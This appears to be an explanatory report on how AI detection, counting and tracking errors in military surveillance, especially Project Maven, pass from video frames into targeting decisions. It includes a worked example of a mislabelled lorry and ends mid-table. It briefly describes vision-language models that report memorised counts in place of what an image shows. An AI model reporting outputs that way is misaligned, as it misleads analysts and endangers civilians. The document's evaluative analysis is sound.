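# Reliability of AI Object Counting and Tracking in Military Intelligence: How Errors Reach Decisions and How to Check Them

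## What the systems do and what the counts are used for

Armed forces collect far more surveillance imagery than their staff can watch. The United States has used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to search that imagery since 2017, and several other states have followed. The software finds vehicles, people and ships, counts them and tracks them over time. Its output goes to intelligence analysts, their commanders and, increasingly, the staff who choose targets. Whether anyone should rely on a count depends on how the software produced it and what it is used for.

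### The job before automation

Most of the early work concerned full-motion video, which is continuous video from a drone or aircraft that analysts watch live or replay afterwards. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the first automated tools reached the field, described the job as largely tedious. Analysts watched screens, counted cars and people, and entered the totals in slides and spreadsheets. A single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and a team working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. Nobody looked at most of the rest. The great strength of the recordings was that after a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could run the video back to see who had planted it, where that person had come from and where they went next.

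People did this work imperfectly. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the American programme, gives the example of five people who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a great deal. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of human watchers that "they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things", in a demonstration covered by DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Stanley was presenting a product, and neither remark comes with an error rate, so they don't show whether automation is more accurate. A machine that misses one truck in five may be better or worse than the analyst it relieves, and only a test of both on the same video would settle it.

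### From sensor to report

The process starts with a camera. Its distance from the ground, its lens and the video compression determine how much detail reaches the software. If one pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground, a six-metre truck spans 30 pixels, while a person seen from directly above spans two or three.

Video is a sequence of still images, or frames, often about 30 a second. A detector, a model that marks objects in a single image, processes the frames one at a time. It draws a box around each region that resembles its training examples, gives the box a class from a fixed list (truck, car, person) and attaches a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers train the detector on images in which people have already drawn and named the boxes. Project Maven, the American programme, began with more than 150,000 such images, as Allen reported, and its team hoped to have a million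 within weeks because the footage would vary widely in altitude, viewing angle, resolution and object density. A detector often produces several overlapping boxes for one truck, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and discards the others.

The system then shows or counts only the detections whose confidence score is above a threshold. Either the developer sets this threshold in advance or the operator sets it on the day.

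A tracker then links detections across frames into one track per object, which is the path the system attributes to that object over time. A common design predicts where each object will be in the next frame, then matches objects to the new detections that are closest to the predicted positions or look most similar. An unmatched detection starts a new track, and a track that goes unmatched for a set number of frames ends. Sometimes the tracker assigns one truck's track to another truck, or starts a new track for the same truck under a new label. Both errors are called identity switches.

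The machine count is the number of objects of a class that the system reports before any correction. It can cover the objects in view at one moment or those that passed a point over a period, and anyone who receives a count needs to know which. The detector alone can count the trucks in view at one moment. To count the trucks that passed a crossroads in an hour, the system counts tracks, so a truck that drives behind a building and comes out under a new label is counted twice.

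The last step is the report, which may be a figure in a written assessment or a marker on a digital map. A reader who sees only "18 trucks" on a slide cannot tell what scores and threshold produced the count. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews and a visit to an exercise, describes the process in the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven. The software highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, then passes the result to the officers who choose targets, to the firing units, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Analysts therefore check what the software highlights, but it does not prompt them to check an image it fails to highlight.

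### Twenty trucks, eighteen reports

Suppose a drone films a car park that holds 20 trucks. This is the ground truth, the correct count established by careful human labelling. The system reports 18 trucks. Sixteen of the reports match real trucks, and two match other things, perhaps a bus and a shipping container. A report of an object that is absent or belongs to another class, like these two, is a false positive. The four real trucks that the system didn't report are missed detections.

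Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, in this example 16 out of 18, or 89%. Recall is the share of the objects present that the system reported, in this example 16 out of 20, or 80%. If a vendor quotes only an "accuracy" of 90%, the buyer can't tell whether that figure is precision, recall or some other measure.

The system made six errors (four missed detections and two false positives), but its count of 18 is only two short of the true 20 because the false positives offset two of the misses. The count is exactly right whenever false positives and missed detections are equal in number, however many there are of each.

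Moving the threshold changes the mix. The 0.7 row in the table below shows the car park as described, and the other rows show what the same detector might report at other thresholds. All figures are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Reports | Correct | False positives | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 89% | 80% |
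| 0.6 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 3 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 19 | 9 | 1 | 68% | 95% |

Lowering the threshold can add reports but not remove them, so recall rises or stays the same, while false positives accumulate and precision usually falls. At a threshold of 0.6, the system reports 20 trucks, which matches the true total, but it misses three real trucks and counts three that don't exist. An operator can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the threshold, but reducing both at once requires a better detector or better imagery.

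The same table shows that a confidence score need not equal the chance that a detection is right. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 adds eight reports, of which two are correct. That is 25%, whereas someone who read the scores as probabilities would expect between 30% and 60%.

### Five uses of the output

The most limited use is cueing, in which the system only directs an analyst's attention. Stanley said the American effort was originally meant to "tip and cue" so that people would not have to stare at a screen for 16 hours a day. A low detection threshold works well here because an analyst can quickly dismiss a false positive. Misses are harder to deal with, because an analyst who has learned to wait for cues may never look at the rest of the imagery.

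Monitoring a site for change means comparing counts over time. If a depot shows 18 trucks on Monday and 27 on Friday, the rise matters more than either total, and a detector that misses a fifth of the trucks every day will still show it. The comparison becomes misleading if the detector's recall, the share of trucks present that it finds, changes between the two days. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm's performance drop as the weather shifted. In a series of counts, that kind of drop looks like trucks leaving.

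To follow a person or vehicle, a system must keep the track on the same target throughout. A detector with excellent precision and recall in every frame does not ensure this. When an analyst traces someone who planted a bomb back to a house, the track may jump to another person in a crowded street, and a single identity switch like this leads the analyst to the wrong house.

Target nomination means proposing an object or place for attack, before approval, so a false positive at this stage is a proposal to attack the wrong thing. Manson recounts that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot to get its coordinates and target them. Stanley's demonstration in March 2026 came close to this. A few mouse clicks produced a "detection", which moved into a workflow where staff compared ways to strike it and chose one.

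The last use is estimating how many civilians are near a target. Missed detections are the more dangerous error here, because each person the system misses makes the strike look safer than it is. Overhead video also shows only people in the open, so even perfect recall on visible people would leave out everyone indoors. Because target nomination needs high precision and the civilian estimate needs high recall, a single detection threshold will work poorly for at least one of them.

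These uses go far beyond the original one. Allen wrote that experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem in which no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Counting cars in drone video fitted that advice. Allen warned at the time that the same video could also help decide whether a person was taking part in hostilities, and so whether forces could lawfully attack them.

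### Project Maven and its platform

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in an April 2017 memo. It started with six members, none of them an AI specialist. By early December, its first algorithms were supporting analysts on drone missions against the armed group Islamic State. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract after its employees protested. Cukor, who had hoped Google would build him a kind of Google Earth for war, took the idea to the data-analysis company Palantir, which led to the Maven Smart System.

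The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then shaped the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ranged from simulations to live fire on practice targets. Probasco found that the corps could match the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people, with about 20. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, which would leave a cell of that size little time to check a detection. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American staff in Europe used the system to find Russian forces and pass their locations to Ukraine. According to Manson, the algorithms they used at first coped poorly with snow and tanks.

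At least 21 companies supplied software or AI during this development, and users can choose which algorithm to run on their data. Maven therefore has no single accuracy figure. Precision and recall apply only to a particular version of a detector, used for one class of object with one kind of sensor. The platform also now does more than detect objects. Manson reports about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals and open sources. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, speed up the paperwork of targeting, but by her account they do not find the targets in the imagery.

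The platform has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports a five-year contract from May 2024, worth up to $480 million, to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the American headquarters that each run operations for a region or a function. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the platform, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026, before the campaign against Iran, and over 100,000 by September, after it. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has offered accounts at every level of command, according to *Marine Corps moves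 to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

User numbers are a poor guide to how many people rely on machine counts, though, because Maven has other uses. Marines now also file routine situation reports through a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Stanley has listed logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the platform's newer uses (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

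According to a Palantir statement quoted in DefenseScoop (2026), Project Maven moved in 2023 to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, and became a program of record there. A program of record has an established place in the defence budget and formal lines of oversight. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System itself also be given that status by the end of September, and moved responsibility for running it from the agency to the Pentagon's AI office. He wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and make clear who answers for performance.

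In late November 2026, Vincent (2026) still referred to the directive in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* and did not report the transition as complete. By then the AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, and its website had stopped listing most of its leaders. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directs the Maven Smart System programme, so outsiders cannot tell who is now responsible for testing it.

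Other forces have similar tools. NATO members took part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and the alliance bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry has added Avengers, a detector for drone video, to its battlefield-management software. Israel has used AI in selecting targets in Gaza. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official who interviewed Manson, thinks the speed and scale were probably beyond what Israel's military could responsibly process, though he does not separate image detection from other kinds of AI.

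## How detection, counting and tracking go wrong

In the car park example, the detector missed four of the 20 trucks and reported two that did not exist. Errors like these have identifiable causes, and most leave a sign on screen that an analyst can learn to recognise. Some arise within a single image, and others appear only when the software links images into tracks. Software that handles both well can still fail when the terrain or weather changes.

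### Small, hidden and look-alike objects

A detector recognises objects by patterns of pixels, so it does worse when an object covers fewer of them. At 20 centimetres per pixel, a truck six metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers about 375 pixels. If the drone climbs to twice the height with the same lens, the truck covers about 94. The detector's confidence score for the truck falls towards the threshold, and the box around the truck starts to flicker or disappears. In a slanted view, this happens first near the top of the screen, where the ground is farthest away. The count is then too low, and the detector misses people and motorcycles before it misses trucks.

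*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Cascade R-CNN, a widely used detector, performed 50% worse on drone images than on ground-level photographs. Faster R-CNN performed 30% worse on a set of images in which people appear very small. Both designs are several years old. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested newer detectors that search for any class name a user types in. One of them reached an F1 score of 0.53 on the easiest of four sets of aerial images. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, and the car park detector would score 0.84. Performance also fell on a set in which many objects measured less than 20 pixels.

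Trees, roofs and smoke hide part or all of an object, a problem known as occlusion. When a tree covers half a truck, the detector's box may shrink to the visible half, the label may change from truck to car, or the detector may report nothing. A circling drone may get a clear view of that truck a minute later. But a truck under a roof stays hidden however long the drone circles, so averaging the count over more frames does not reduce the undercount.

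Detectors also confuse objects that look alike. From above, a bus and a box truck are both long rectangles, and the detector has to pick a class from its fixed list or score the object below the threshold. On the screen, the label flips between two classes, or a bounding box appears around a piece of scenery. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), *The Economist*'s review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, gives examples of scenery mislabelled as objects. Early algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and a year later the software in Afghanistan mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

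When a detector confuses two kinds of vehicle, the total number of vehicles can still be right while the count for each kind is wrong. Finer classes make this worse. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* reports the largest drop in performance on images that required the detector to distinguish 37 types of vehicles, ships and buildings. Counts from the same detector therefore deserve less trust as the classes get narrower, from "vehicles" to "trucks" to one model of rocket launcher.

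### Crowded scenes and overlapping boxes

Non-maximum suppression, the clean-up step that removes duplicate boxes, causes errors of its own. It measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the overlap exceeds a limit, often 0.5, it deletes the box with the lower score. It cannot distinguish two boxes on one truck from boxes on two trucks parked close together.

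Suppose a detector finds every lorry in a row of 20, each 16.5 metres long and 2.55 metres wide, parked side by side with their centres three metres apart. Many detectors draw boxes with sides parallel to the edges of the image. While the lorries point straight up the screen, their boxes don't overlap, and the software keeps all 20. Once the drone has turned by 45 degrees, each lorry lies diagonally and needs a square box about 13.5 metres across. The area shared by two neighbouring boxes is now 55% of their combined area, so the software can't keep both. It keeps between seven and ten lorries, depending on which boxes score highest. The other lorries appear on the screen without boxes, and the count falls and recovers as the drone circles.

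Some detectors avoid this by drawing boxes that rotate with the object, and *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) provides a set of drone images for testing them. Raising the overlap limit would also keep the lorries in the count, but it would let more real duplicates through. Some already get through. For example, a box around a cab 2.5 metres long overlaps the box around the whole lorry by only 0.15, so the system keeps both and counts the lorry twice.

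People in a crowd are even harder to count because they hide one another in a slanted view. The undercount grows as the crowd gets denser. A detector that correctly counts ten people in a square may miss a large share of 500 people in the same square, so an accurate count on a quiet day is weak evidence that the detector will be accurate on a busy one.

### Flicker and over-detection in Somalia

Some detection faults appear only in video. Project Maven's first users met one in Somalia, where the algorithms processed each frame separately, as Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The algorithms might find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so its box kept appearing and disappearing, which distracted the operators.

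A score that hovers around the threshold is enough to cause this flicker. If a truck scores 0.71, 0.69 and 0.72 in successive frames and the threshold is 0.7, its box disappears in the second frame. Suppose a detector finds each of 20 trucks in 80% of frames, and the misses are independent. The count per frame would average 16, but it would vary and sometimes reach 20. One analyst might report the average and another the highest count, a difference of four trucks. Real misses tend to last longer than one frame because successive frames look almost alike.

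In Somalia, more than half of the software's detections were wrong, and the operators soon disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book. Even a low rate of false positives produces frequent errors in video. At 30 frames a second, software that mistakes a rock for a person in one frame out of 10,000 will do so about 11 times an hour.

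Later, a Maven worker who had screened drone video helped the operators adjust the display. They had to choose whether to mark a detection with an open box or a filled blob, since a blob could cover a weapon on a person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software then found someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

Over-detection continued after these early versions. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, an area of ten kilometres by ten would yield 1,000 incorrect detections.

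### How a tracker follows an object

To predict where an object will be in the next frame, a tracker stores a position and a velocity for every track and computes:

predicted position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

It then looks for a detection nearby. Suppose it predicts a truck 150 pixels from the left edge of the image, and the detector finds one at 154. The tracker settles on a point between the two:

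new position = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1. With K at 0.5, the new position is 152. The Kalman filter, a common method, sets K according to how uncertain the prediction and the detection are. A low K works well when the detector's boxes jitter, but the track then reacts late when the truck turns.

When several objects are in view, the tracker measures the distance between each predicted position and each detection, and often adds a score for how different the two look. It then chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total and rejects any pair that is too far apart. A track with no match continues on prediction alone for a limited time before the tracker ends it. Many trackers start a track only after a new object has appeared in several frames, which removes most one-frame false positives.

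Frequent frames make it easy to match detections from one frame to the next. At 20 centimetres per pixel, a truck doing 36 kilometres an hour moves 50 pixels in a second. At 30 frames a second, it moves less than two pixels between frames, so the nearest detection is almost always the right one. If a poor radio link delivers only one frame a second, the truck moves more than its own length between frames, and the tracker depends on its estimate of the truck's velocity. When a convoy brakes, a truck's predicted position can then land on the truck in front.

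### Broken tracks, identity switches and repeat counts

If a tracker keeps the track of a hidden object for only one second, it drops the track of a truck that spends four seconds behind a building. When the truck reappears, the number beside it on the screen changes from, say, 12 to 47. If 100 trucks pass and this happens once to 30 of them, the system reports 130 trucks.

A longer memory would save many of these tracks but cause more identity switches. After four seconds, the tracker predicts that the truck will be 40 metres farther on. If that truck has stopped behind the building and another has just driven past, the tracker may give the second truck the first one's label. The analyst would then see one unbroken track, with no sign of the error.

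A tracker sometimes swaps the labels of two objects. For example, two people walk towards each other, meet under an awning and turn back the way they came. A tracker that relies on position and velocity predicts that each will keep walking in the same direction, so it swaps their labels. It still counts two people, but an analyst who follows either track is now following the wrong person. For this reason, tracking metrics usually score identity errors separately from missed detections.

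Comparing appearance helps only when the objects look different, and from above they often don't. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) tested a harder version of the task, in which software matched a target seen from a drone with the same target seen from the ground. The software's first choice was right 36% of the time with the drone at 10 metres and 16% at 15 metres. At 15 metres, the right target was among its ten best candidates only 36% of the time. Military drones usually fly far higher but carry much stronger lenses, so these percentages don't transfer to them, but the results show how quickly appearance becomes less useful as detail is lost.

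Objects that leave the picture and return can inflate a count much further. If a camera sweeps four times over a depot with ten parked trucks, and each gap between sweeps is longer than the tracker's memory, the system may record 40 tracks. Converting positions to map coordinates lets the software recognise a parked truck that hasn't moved. This doesn't work for a truck that has moved, and the software can mistake a new truck in the same space for the old one.

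### From Afghanistan to the Philippines and Ukraine

All these errors become more frequent when a detector processes images unlike those it was trained on, a mismatch called distribution shift. *Point, click, destroy*, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Project Maven's models had success rates of 70% in Afghanistan, which fell to 30% in the Philippines. The models had been trained to find people against dusty yellow ground, but the background was now thick green jungle. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson put the accuracy in the Philippines at 30% or lower and added that the objects had changed as well as the background.

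Neither account defines success or accuracy. If the figures mean recall, the models would have found 14 of 20 vehicles in Afghanistan and six of 20 in the Philippines. The drop is hard to see on screen, because a display with few boxes looks the same whether the scene has few vehicles or the detector is missing them.

In Ukraine, the algorithms at first performed poorly with snow and tanks, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Manson told The Wire China that the software also could not identify tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so it was useless for assessing damage. If a detector instead labels such wrecks as tanks, the tank count includes vehicles that can no longer fight and doesn't fall after a successful strike.

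According to Bateman and Manson, the team gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, at times overnight. Scores recovered after some time. A force that relies on such a detector in a new place may have to fight the first days of a war while the detector's scores are still low.

At sea, a drop of spray on a camera lens can interrupt tracking, and some of the drone boats meant to carry ship-recognition software have only one camera. Each interruption may break a track, so the system can count a ship twice if it loses the ship and finds it again. The United States has collected a great deal of imagery of Chinese vessels since 2023 and has demonstrated an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer, but Manson also told The Wire China that accuracy was still below what anyone would want.

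Poor labels can make a detector less accurate even when its training images resemble the scenes where it is used. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and some became so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images. A detector learns the mistakes in its labels. One algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

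### What researchers have measured

Manson's figures come from interviews and lack test protocols. Published experiments are better documented, though those that test detectors in a new region use still images. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors on images from New Zealand or from DOTA, a public collection of aerial images, and tested them on images of Utah. They then trained the detectors with synthetic images that imitated Utah and repeated the test.

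The scores below are average precision (AP50), a detector's precision averaged over the full range of recall. AP50 normally counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. In this experiment, that meant placing the vehicle's centre within about 1.5 metres of its true position.

| Detector | New Zealand images only | With synthetic Utah images | DOTA images only | With synthetic Utah images |
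|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1% | 69.3% | 52.5% | 75.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2% | 68.8% | 57.6% | 68.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| ViTDet | 55.7% | 72.0% | 50.4% | 67.1% |

Every detector improved, by between 4 and 23 percentage points. All the images had the same ground resolution, 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so the size of the vehicles in pixels doesn't explain the original shortfall. At least part of it therefore came from unfamiliar scenery. The ranking of the detectors also changed with the training images. YOLOv5 narrowly led after training on images from New Zealand, while YOLOv8 led by almost 14 points after training on DOTA. A buyer who chooses the detector that performs best in one region may not get the best one for another.

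A detector can do worse in some neighbourhoods than in others within a single region. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, tested nine combinations of detector and training data on 5,453 synthetic images of nine kinds of scene. Urban scenes scored more than a point below the overall average in all nine tests, and industrial scenes did so in seven. The team then added about 2,000 real images for each kind of scene in which a detector was weak. Eight of the nine combinations improved, by up to 13 points, although the test images were still synthetic. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images instead made two of the three detector designs worse in most kinds of scene, which suggests that more data helps only if it covers the scenes where the detector is weak.

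A drone's altitude affects how large an object appears in an image and what it looks like. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* found that cars, motorcycles and pedestrians looked markedly different across the heights at which its drones flew, starting at 30 metres. *TDBench* (2025) used a simulator to vary a drone's height from 5 to 150 metres and asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, whether an object was present. Accuracy generally fell as height increased, but very low flight also caused problems because large objects no longer fitted in the picture.

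There is less evidence on weather. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes object detection in drone images under adverse conditions as largely unexplored, and *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) says researchers have studied tracking in fog even less than detection. The second paper also cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up each image before detection. A supplier offering a filter to remove haze should therefore have to show that it improves detection, not just that it makes the images clearer.

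### Deliberate deception

An opponent can cause any of these errors on purpose. Camouflage and concealment cause missed detections, and decoys cause false positives. Detectors are especially vulnerable to decoys because they rely on how an object looks from above, which doesn't show whether it works, so a good decoy gets a steady bounding box with a high confidence score.

Deception also undermines the usual way of correcting a count. If a detector misses a fifth of trucks in tests, an analyst can adjust later counts for that, provided the misses follow the same pattern. An opponent who hides trucks at one depot and puts decoys at another changes the pattern and controls where the errors occur. Error rates measured without deception are then of little use for correcting the count at either depot, and analysts need other kinds of intelligence.

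### Counting by vision-language models

The language models in the Maven Smart System reportedly do not search imagery for targets, but many such models now accept images, so a user could ask one how many vehicles a picture shows. A vision-language model converts the image into numbers and generates its answer word by word. It doesn't mark objects unless the user asks for boxes around them, so an analyst who receives the answer "18" can't see which 18 objects it refers to.

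Vision-language models can miscount objects even in very simple pictures. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, used only basic shapes such as triangles and circles. The models counted reliably when an image held one type of shape but failed substantially when it mixed several. A depot with trucks, trailers and cars poses the same difficulty, with more clutter. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tested seven models and found that errors depended on the number and type of objects, their arrangement and the presence of distracting items.

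Vision-language models can also rely on memorised patterns instead of counting what is in the picture. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. If a missile battery normally has six launchers and one has left, a model that does this may still report six, hiding the change an analyst is looking for.

The errors may come more from how the models turn what they perceive into an answer than from perception itself. Alghisi and colleagues traced them to the last step, which converts the model's internal signals into words, and retraining that step alone raised accuracy by up to 21%. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) similarly found a signal for the count inside the models and improved their answers by strengthening it. Both results suggest that developers can reduce the problem, but people using a finished product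 cannot make either repair themselves.

*GroundCount* (2026) found that small models, with up to four billion parameters, answered between 64% and 75% of counting questions correctly. Counting was their weakest task in the standard test. The largest current models may do considerably better, because they are far bigger and newer than these, and also newer than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Aerial images make detection even harder. Fang and colleagues found that vision-language models did poorly even at telling whether an aerial image contained a car. Panev and colleagues had two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Moondream 2, draw boxes around vehicles in real aerial images, then pooled the boxes and asked a person to check them. The checker approved 69% of the boxes in desert scenes near Phoenix, 65% in urban Miami and 48% in industrial Los Angeles. Because these rates are for the pooled boxes,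 either model alone may have had better precision. The rates also don't account for vehicles that both models missed.

*GroundCount* proposes giving the vision-language model the output of a dedicated object detector. In a military platform, the language model would then repeat the detector's count instead of counting objects itself. The count would include the detector's errors, but an analyst could check the detector's bounding boxes against the image.

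## How an error travels from a video frame to a decision

An analyst who has the image open can check a bounding box in seconds, but people who use the result later often have only a figure in a report, a marker on a map or a proposal to strike. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) divides the path from sensor to attack into four steps: take a sensor reading, classify the object, judge whether the reading is reliable, and decide whether to fire. Several people may handle the result between classification and firing. Each adds something to it, and some of the uncertainty about the original classification usually gets lost.

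### From a lorry to a target

In this invented example, a drone films a farmer's lorry loaded with irrigation pipes. Armed forces divide the work that follows in different ways. The detector classifies the lorry as a rocket launcher with a confidence score of 0.72, just above the threshold of 0.7.

Detection adds a box, a class and a score, and drops the alternatives. The detector may have given "truck" a score of 0.68, but the operator sees only "rocket launcher". An analyst watching the video could still notice the pipes, and also knows things the score doesn't reflect. *Context Exploitation* gives the example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kyiv and once over New York. The Kyiv report is far easier to believe, even though both have the same score.

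The tracker then links the boxes into a path and gives the whole path one class. Suppose the detector labelled the lorry a launcher in 60% of frames and a truck in the rest. A tracker that takes the most common label reports a launcher without showing that the frames disagreed, though an analyst who replayed the track would see the label change. Tracking can also remove errors, because the most common label replaces a wrong label that lasts one frame. *FalconTrack* (2026), which tested software that lets a drone follow a moving object, reports that its controller could sometimes recover from one-frame failures. But the pipes look much the same in every frame, so tracking doesn't remove this error.

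Over three nights, the lorry stops at the same walled farm. The system now has a pattern of movement that links a launcher to the farm. The three sightings look like separate pieces of evidence, but they all come from one mistake about the lorry. Patterns also depend on assumptions about what behaviour means. In Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, the researcher Arthur Holland Michel gives the example of people digging beside a road at night. Software might treat this as a sign of bomb-laying, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. In the lorry's case, someone who knows the district could notice that lorries visit every farm there at this time of year.

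An analyst then writes that the farm "probably shelters a rocket launcher". This sentence adds an interpretation and omits the score, the threshold and the frames labelled "truck". Including the score would help only if someone had checked such scores against actual results. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, although its stated confidence was 90%. A reviewer could still catch the error by asking what evidence besides the video supports the analyst's sentence.

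Target nomination adds coordinates, a priority and a place in a queue. If the form has no field for "probably", the word disappears. Staff also start working out how to strike the launcher rather than whether it is one. An intelligence officer or legal adviser who asked for the original video could still see the pipes.

Next, staff estimate how many civilians are at the farm, perhaps from a detector's count of people in the same video. That count may omit people who are indoors and others the detector missed. The first error can also lower this estimate, because staff may mistake farm workers for the launcher's crew. An analyst who had watched the farm for several days might know that families live there.

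Choosing a weapon adds a point of impact and an area of expected damage. Staff may choose a larger weapon for a launcher than for a lorry, so the wrong label can increase the danger to everyone left out of the civilian estimate. If the planning software accepts only one number for civilians, it also drops the uncertainty around that number. A weapons specialist might notice that the coordinates fall on a barn, but has little reason to question what is inside.

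Finally, a commander approves or refuses the strike. Approval adds authority to a proposal that may no longer contain any sign of doubt. The commander can still ask for the video, wait or refuse if there is time.

Software can merge several of these stages, which people used to carry out separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discusses such systems in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned from Holland Michel. It says the user may have nothing left to do except approve or reject a plan, and it warns of "cascading errors" that continue through all later functions. In the lorry example, each merged stage removes a person who might have noticed the pipes.

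Holland Michel objects to the phrase "the machine got it wrong". He argues that software produces outputs according to its design, and that the people who act on those outputs are responsible for catching a misidentification. He adds that an operator who could not have known about the system's hidden assumptions is not fully to blame. It is therefore important to pass on any doubts about an output, because a commander who receives only coordinates and a recommendation cannot take those doubts into account.

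### What each kind of error does

As the lorry example shows, a false positive can create a target, but it gives later staff something to examine, whereas a missed detection does not. Missed civilians make a strike look safer than it is, and missed enemy vehicles may lead a commander to send troops down a road that only looks empty.

An identity switch can move suspicion from one vehicle to another. Suppose a drone follows a white pickup from a weapons store, and the pickup passes under a bridge beside a second white pickup. If the tracker swaps their labels, the second pickup's track will wrongly include the visit to the weapons store. An analyst could catch the switch by replaying the video from the seconds around the bridge, but the final map does not show the bridge.

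Many errors make no difference to a decision. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) studied this in driving, with a braking rule that considers only detected objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and chooses between keeping speed, decelerating and braking hard. An extra or missing object matters only if it changes the rule's choice. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) makes the same point about automated planning in general, noting that scenes that differ in many detections can lead to the same action, while one missed object can change it. A depot count of 38 trucks instead of 40 will rarely alter a plan, but one missed bus beside a target could.

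The two kinds of error can also have opposite effects on how well a system seems to work. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) examined a robot that must stop for pedestrians and divided its wrong decisions between faulty perception and the stopping rule. For one configuration, perception accounted for 47.8 percentage points of the missed-danger rate in one setting and 74.0 in another. Perception errors also slightly reduced the number of unnecessary stops, because the robot could not stop for people it had not detected. Similarly, a military that judged its civilian-detection software by how seldom it delayed a strike would rate the software more highly when it missed more people.

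### Twenty crossings and ten people

Small error rates grow quickly when a result depends on many steps. Suppose a track survives each crossing or occlusion with probability 0.95. Assume also that these events are independent, meaning that what happens at one crossing does not affect the chances at the next. The probabilities then multiply:

chance of no switch in 20 crossings = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The tracker has therefore switched vehicles at least once in about 64% of such cases. A second switch could restore the right vehicle by luck, but an analyst can't count on that. By the 14th crossing, the track has less than a 50% chance of being intact. For a 90% chance of staying intact through 20 crossings, the tracker would have to get each crossing right 99.5% of the time. A car in a busy city could pass 20 other vehicles, trees and bridges within minutes, and the screen may show one unbroken track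 throughout.

The same arithmetic applies to people near a building. If the system independently detects each of ten people with probability 0.7, it detects all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. On average it detects seven, and in about 62% of cases it misses at least three.

| Chance of seeing each person | Chance of seeing all ten | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
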